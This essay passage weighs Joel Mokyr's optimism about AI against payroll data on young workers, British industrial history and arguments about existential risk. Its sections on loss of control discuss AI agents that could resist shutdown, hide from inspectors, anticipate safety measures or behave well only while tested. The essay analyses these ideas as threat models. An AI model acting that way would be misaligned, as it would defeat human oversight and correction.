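Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, have better data. They follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, through June 2026, at firms that use the payroll company ADP, and sort occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could do. They find no widespread displacement. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% from November 2022, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by 10% in the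 other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three. Older workers show no comparable gap. The gap among young workers comes from reduced hiring, and is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks rather than to help them with the work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused this. Exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Without controls, employment of young workers in the most exposed group fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. Of the controls, education matters most. Adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees halves the difference. Further controls for interest rates and remote work bring it to 8 points, which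 is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Something other than AI might be hurting graduates, or AI might be hurting them because it does graduate work.

Several other American studies have found no widespread decline in jobs exposed to AI. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of chatbot use to official records and in 2025 reported almost no effect on earnings or hours. But their data come from the first two years after ChatGPT's release, when AI could do much less.

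If AI is responsible for the American pattern, the losses are falling on a different generation than they did among the weavers. The weavers lost their trade, but their children could enter new ones. Now experienced workers are keeping their jobs while young people struggle to get a first one. The gap is still small in the economy as a whole, because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample.

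### Mokyr's answers

Mokyr told Marketplace in October 2025 that some people always end up "on the losing end of the stick" and that there is very little one can do about it. "It's the price you pay for progress," he said, and the alternative, a stagnant society, is worse. But a society can have progress and also compensate the people it harms, because if the gains exceed the losses, the winners can make up the losses and still come out ahead. "Price" is also an odd word for losses that fell on the weavers when other people got the goods.

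He also recommends more flexible training, so that people can switch tasks when theirs becomes obsolete. This is sensible as long as there is another task to switch to and AI does not learn it first. But in the payroll study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues think that AI may more easily replace the written-down knowledge taught in schools than the tacit knowledge people pick up on the job. If so, young people need experience more than courses, and they miss out on it when firms stop hiring beginners.

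In 2015 Mokyr and his co-authors expected food, clothing and housing to become relatively less expensive, and hoped this would make access to basic goods more equal even as incomes became less equal. British history shows that this depends on which goods become cheap. Falling cloth prices benefited workers less than they boosted the output figures, because workers had to spend so much on food. AI may make software and entertainment almost free without lowering the price of a flat in a crowded city by much.

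Mokyr is right that GDP misses free goods, but it also misses harms. The longer hours and unhealthy workplaces that Voth describes do not appear in the wage series. Mokyr himself writes in the Bocconi piece that estimates of past productivity growth are "seriously biased upward" if they leave out harmful side effects. Better measurement could therefore make the record look better or worse.

That leaves redistribution, which the 2015 paper treats as a distinct possibility for some classes of workers. Mokyr and colleagues do not say who would pay. If labour's share of income shrinks, taxes on wages will raise less, and more of the money will have to come from the owners of capital, land and computing power. Those owners would be richer than before, and so better able to lobby against higher taxes or move abroad.

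They also don't say who would enact it. They suggest the change could be as large as the New Deal or the creation of the German welfare state. But Bismarck introduced social insurance partly to win workers away from the socialists, and Roosevelt depended on workers' votes. England's precedent is less encouraging. From the 1790s, many parishes topped up low rural wages under the Speenhamland system, at the expense of local property owners. In 1834, near the end of Allen's pause, a Parliament elected by property owners cut this relief sharply.

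Mokyr wrote in the Bocconi piece that a technological solution to the harmful side effects of inventions seems "more likely than a political one". That may be true of pollution, but who owns the machines and who pays the taxes will remain political questions.

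## Can history say anything about catastrophe or loss of control?

A government can compensate workers for lost wages, even if it does so late or badly, but nobody could repair the damage from a disaster that left no survivors. Mokyr doubts that AI will cause such a disaster. He makes his fullest argument about technology going wrong in the Bocconi piece.

### Inventions that bite back

Mokyr calls an invention's unforeseen, usually harmful effects "bite-back", a term he took from the historian Edward Tenner's book *Why Things Bite Back* (1996). Lead additives stopped car engines from knocking but turned out to be highly toxic. Chlorofluorocarbons worked well in spray cans but damaged the ozone layer. The Haber-Bosch process of 1912 takes nitrogen from the air to make fertiliser, and Mokyr credits it with half the nutrients in the world's crops by 2000. Decades passed before anyone suspected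 that the fertiliser was also creating "dead zones" in coastal waters.

Once people notice the harm, they look for a technical fix or a substitute. The fix may also cause harm and need a fix of its own. Global harms are harder to repair than local ones, because a country can deal with its own asbestos but can't repair the ozone layer alone. Even so, Mokyr thinks that humans "learn, adapt, and correct", and that repairing technology with better technology has worked "more often than not".

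His claims about AI are harder to reconcile. Scientists can estimate the odds of different outcomes from climate change, but Mokyr says nobody knows enough to do the same for AI's side effects. Yet he finds it "hard to see" how AI could threaten the human race as thermonuclear bombs do. He is thinking of autocrats and criminals who use AI to spy, steal and cause chaos, and fears they could destroy trust and, with it, democratic society.

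If nobody can model what AI will do, failing to see how it could kill everyone is weak evidence that it can't. For decades, nobody saw how spray cans could harm the ozone layer. A success rate of "more often than not" is reassuring only if people can try again after a failure.

### What survivors can infer

Historians can only study disasters that left somebody to study them. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this makes the past look safer than it was. The paper is mainly about natural hazards such as asteroids, and is not a response to Mokyr.

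Their reasoning can be illustrated with a hundred imaginary planets, each with an even chance of a volcanic eruption so large that it wipes out the inhabitants nine times out of ten. About fifty planets have the eruption, and the inhabitants survive on five of those. That leaves fifty-five inhabited planets, of which only five, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. The true chance was 50%, or 5.5 times higher. The deadlier the event, the larger this error. For events certain to kill everyone, the three authors write, we "should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

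Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, disagrees. In the example, the risk is known in advance, but real people have to estimate it, and their own survival is evidence about it. If fatal eruptions were common, a long line of generations would be very unlikely. Thomas imagines a Martian studying Earth's history, who has no blind spot because her existence does not depend on Earth's luck. She would conclude from Earth's long survival that such eruptions are rare, and people on Earth, who have the same evidence, should conclude the same. By Thomas's calculation, the blind spot's effect and the evidence from survival cancel out.

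Thomas seems to have the stronger case, because what matters is the evidence people have, not whether they could have had different evidence.

This helps Mokyr less than it might appear to, because the two sides largely agree that history offers little guidance on AI. Thomas also says that there is little to go on when a catastrophe would come from a new technology, and Ćirković and colleagues say that deep history is generally a poor guide to man-made hazards.

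### How much 250 safe years prove

Suppose that survival since the Industrial Revolution does count as evidence about the risk of a terminal accident, meaning one from which civilisation never recovers. If the chance of such an accident is a constant *p* per year, the chance of getting through 250 years without one is (1 − *p*)^250, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.2%. At 95% confidence, the record therefore rules out only annual risks above about 1.2%. An annual risk of 1.2% adds up to about 70% over a century.

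That is the highest risk consistent with the record, not the most likely one. If the risk had been 0.1% a year, the chance of 250 safe years would have been 78%, and at 0.01% it would have been 98%. These chances are so close that the record is barely evidence for one risk over the other, although a risk of 0.1% a year means a 10% chance of disaster per century and 0.01% means 1%.

Most of the 250 years arguably should not count. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that, apart from a comet or asteroid impact, there were probably no significant existential risks before the mid-twentieth century. A mill boiler could kill the people near it but not end civilisation. If only the 81 years since the first atomic test count, the limit rises to 3.6% a year, or about 97% over a century, which excludes almost no estimates of the risk.

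Both calculations also assume that AI is about as dangerous as the technologies before it. If AI can do things no earlier machine could, the safe years of steam and electricity are weak evidence of how dangerous it is, and its own record is only a few years long.

### Learning from the first mistake

Bostrom calls a risk existential if it could wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanently and drastically limit what that life can achieve. Neither the Black Death nor the world wars came close to doing either. He argues that people cannot manage such risks by waiting to see what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it, because they would not get a second attempt. Mokyr's essay relies on this method, although Bostrom was not responding to Mokyr.

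Bostrom's first man-made example is the atomic test of 1945, which some people feared would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists could not settle that by trial and error, so they did calculations beforehand. They could do this because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well, or, in Mokyr's terms, had a wide enough epistemic base. Mokyr says nothing like it exists for AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute apply similar reasoning to AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains, they think people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, which could threaten humanity's survival. Developers can test weaker systems as often as they like, but those tests have to prepare them for a system that could defeat any attempt to correct it.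 A commenter on the LessWrong post *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* distinguishes between failures people can learn from and failure that "kills the observer".

The post objects that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss accidents in reactors and spacecraft, but not the reactors that worked or the crews that came home. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark, where each rung brings a larger reward until the top one explodes. According to the post, experience with AI so far does not suggest that the world is like this. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, quoted by a commenter under *Irretrievability or Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, accuses Yudkowsky of confusing the claim that the first critical attempt has to succeed with the claim that earlier experiments teach nothing. Christiano rejects the second claim.

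Christiano is right to separate the two claims, and the objection to Mokyr depends only on the one about the critical attempt. It is still disputed whether lessons from weaker systems will hold for much stronger ones. A safe record with weaker systems does not settle whether the strongest will cause a catastrophe.

### Machines that might resist repair

Unlike asbestos, an AI agent (a system that acts in pursuit of a goal) might hide from inspectors and resist being removed. It would not need to hate people or fear death to do so, because being switched off would get in the way of almost any goal. In one of Bostrom's examples, a superintelligent machine asked to solve a mathematical problem turns the whole solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

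Mokyr uses the term "red queen effect" for problems that adapt to attempts to solve them. Insects and bacteria develop resistance to the poisons people use on them, and criminals adapt their malware to new defences. "Such wars are never quite won," he writes. He applies this to people who misuse AI, but not to AI itself. Unlike bacteria, which cannot anticipate the next antibiotic, a capable AI might anticipate the next safety measure.

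In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), a response to Yudkowsky and Soares, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu complain that it is hard to test a prediction that AI will behave well until it is strong enough to take over. The complaint is fair, but it does not make the prediction false. If an AI could tell when people were testing it, good behaviour in tests would be poor evidence that it was safe. Asbestos did not pose this problem, because it was no safer during an inspection than at any other time.

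Mokyr's theory of knowledge also gives critics an argument. He says that inventions with a narrow epistemic base are likely to have unexpected consequences. AI fits that description because developers know how to train a large model but often cannot explain why it behaves as it does. In its introduction to his essay, Bocconi warns that the gap between technology and understanding "may pose humanity's greatest risk", a stronger claim than any Mokyr makes in the essay.

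A narrow base makes surprises likely, but not necessarily fatal. Engineers also built steam engines before they had a theory to explain them, and they learned from the boilers that exploded. AI researchers can inspect every number inside a model and repeat an experiment thousands of times, while eighteenth-century doctors could not study their patients this way. Still, Mokyr's theory gives no reason to expect that AI's surprises will be small.

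### Is AI a normal technology?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a view close to Mokyr's. They call AI "normal" in the way electricity and the internet are, which allows for enormous effects, but they reject treating it like a separate species. They expect AI to spread gradually, because organisations change slowly and want proof that a system is reliable before trusting it with important decisions. They therefore favour resilience, meaning preparing society to absorb many kinds of harm and recover from them.

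This gives a reason, which Mokyr's optimism otherwise lacks, to expect warnings before disasters. If nobody gives AI much power until it has proved itself in less important work, most failures will be small enough to learn from. But a good record in minor work would mean little if an AI behaved well only until it had more power. And resilience helps only when enough of society remains intact to recover.

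A lack of precedent does not make a disaster likely, however. Some people feared that particle colliders could destroy the Earth by triggering a collapse of the vacuum. Ćirković and colleagues do not accept the Earth's survival as proof that colliders are safe, but they cite a separate estimate, based on when planets formed, that puts the rate of such collapses in the Milky Way below one in a billion a year. Physicists could put an upper limit on that risk without a record of past disasters, but nobody has a comparable estimate showing that the risk from AI is either low or high.

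### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear weapons come closest to a precedent. People built something that might end civilisation and have lived with it for 81 years. Warheads have no goals and cannot copy themselves, which makes them easier to control than AI might be. But people designed them to kill, while most AI has more useful purposes.

Mokyr himself takes little comfort from this record. He told Freakonomics Radio that the nuclear threat will grow because the world is doing a poor job of stopping proliferation. He recalled that people in the 1980s felt they could survive anything, having survived the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. He no longer trusts that feeling, because the world has changed. The same caution should apply to AI, which, if transformative, would change the world more than a few additional nuclear states would.

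The bomb also fits badly with his account of repair, because no invention has made it harmless. People have relied on deterrence, treaties and some luck, although Mokyr's essay expects technology to solve such problems more readily than politics does.

### Can institutions keep up?

Mokyr's largest concession is about the speed of change. He told Marketplace that major technological changes used to be slow enough for institutions to adjust, but that if change is very quick, "things could happen that nobody expects". In his Nobel lecture, he compared this to evolution, in which species can adapt to a changing environment unless it changes too fast, and sudden shocks can cause mass extinctions. He worries that technological change is accelerating, and that the acceleration is increasing.

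This is hard to square with the advice to move faster that Chicago Booth Review's editors attribute to him. His reason is that standing still also has dangers. He told the Nobel Prize interviewer that without AI it will be very hard to cope with a changing climate.

The advice would be consistent if institutions could also move faster, but Mokyr has reason to doubt that they will. He likes to quote his teacher Douglass North's observation that economic historians speak of technological progress but only of institutional change, because institutions sometimes get worse. If institutions cannot speed up, faster AI widens the gap between technology and institutions that Mokyr fears. He could avoid this by being selective about which uses of AI to speed up. Using AI to find better battery materials does not require releasing autonomous agents on the internet, and delaying more powerful agents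 by some months would make little difference to a climate problem that unfolds over decades.
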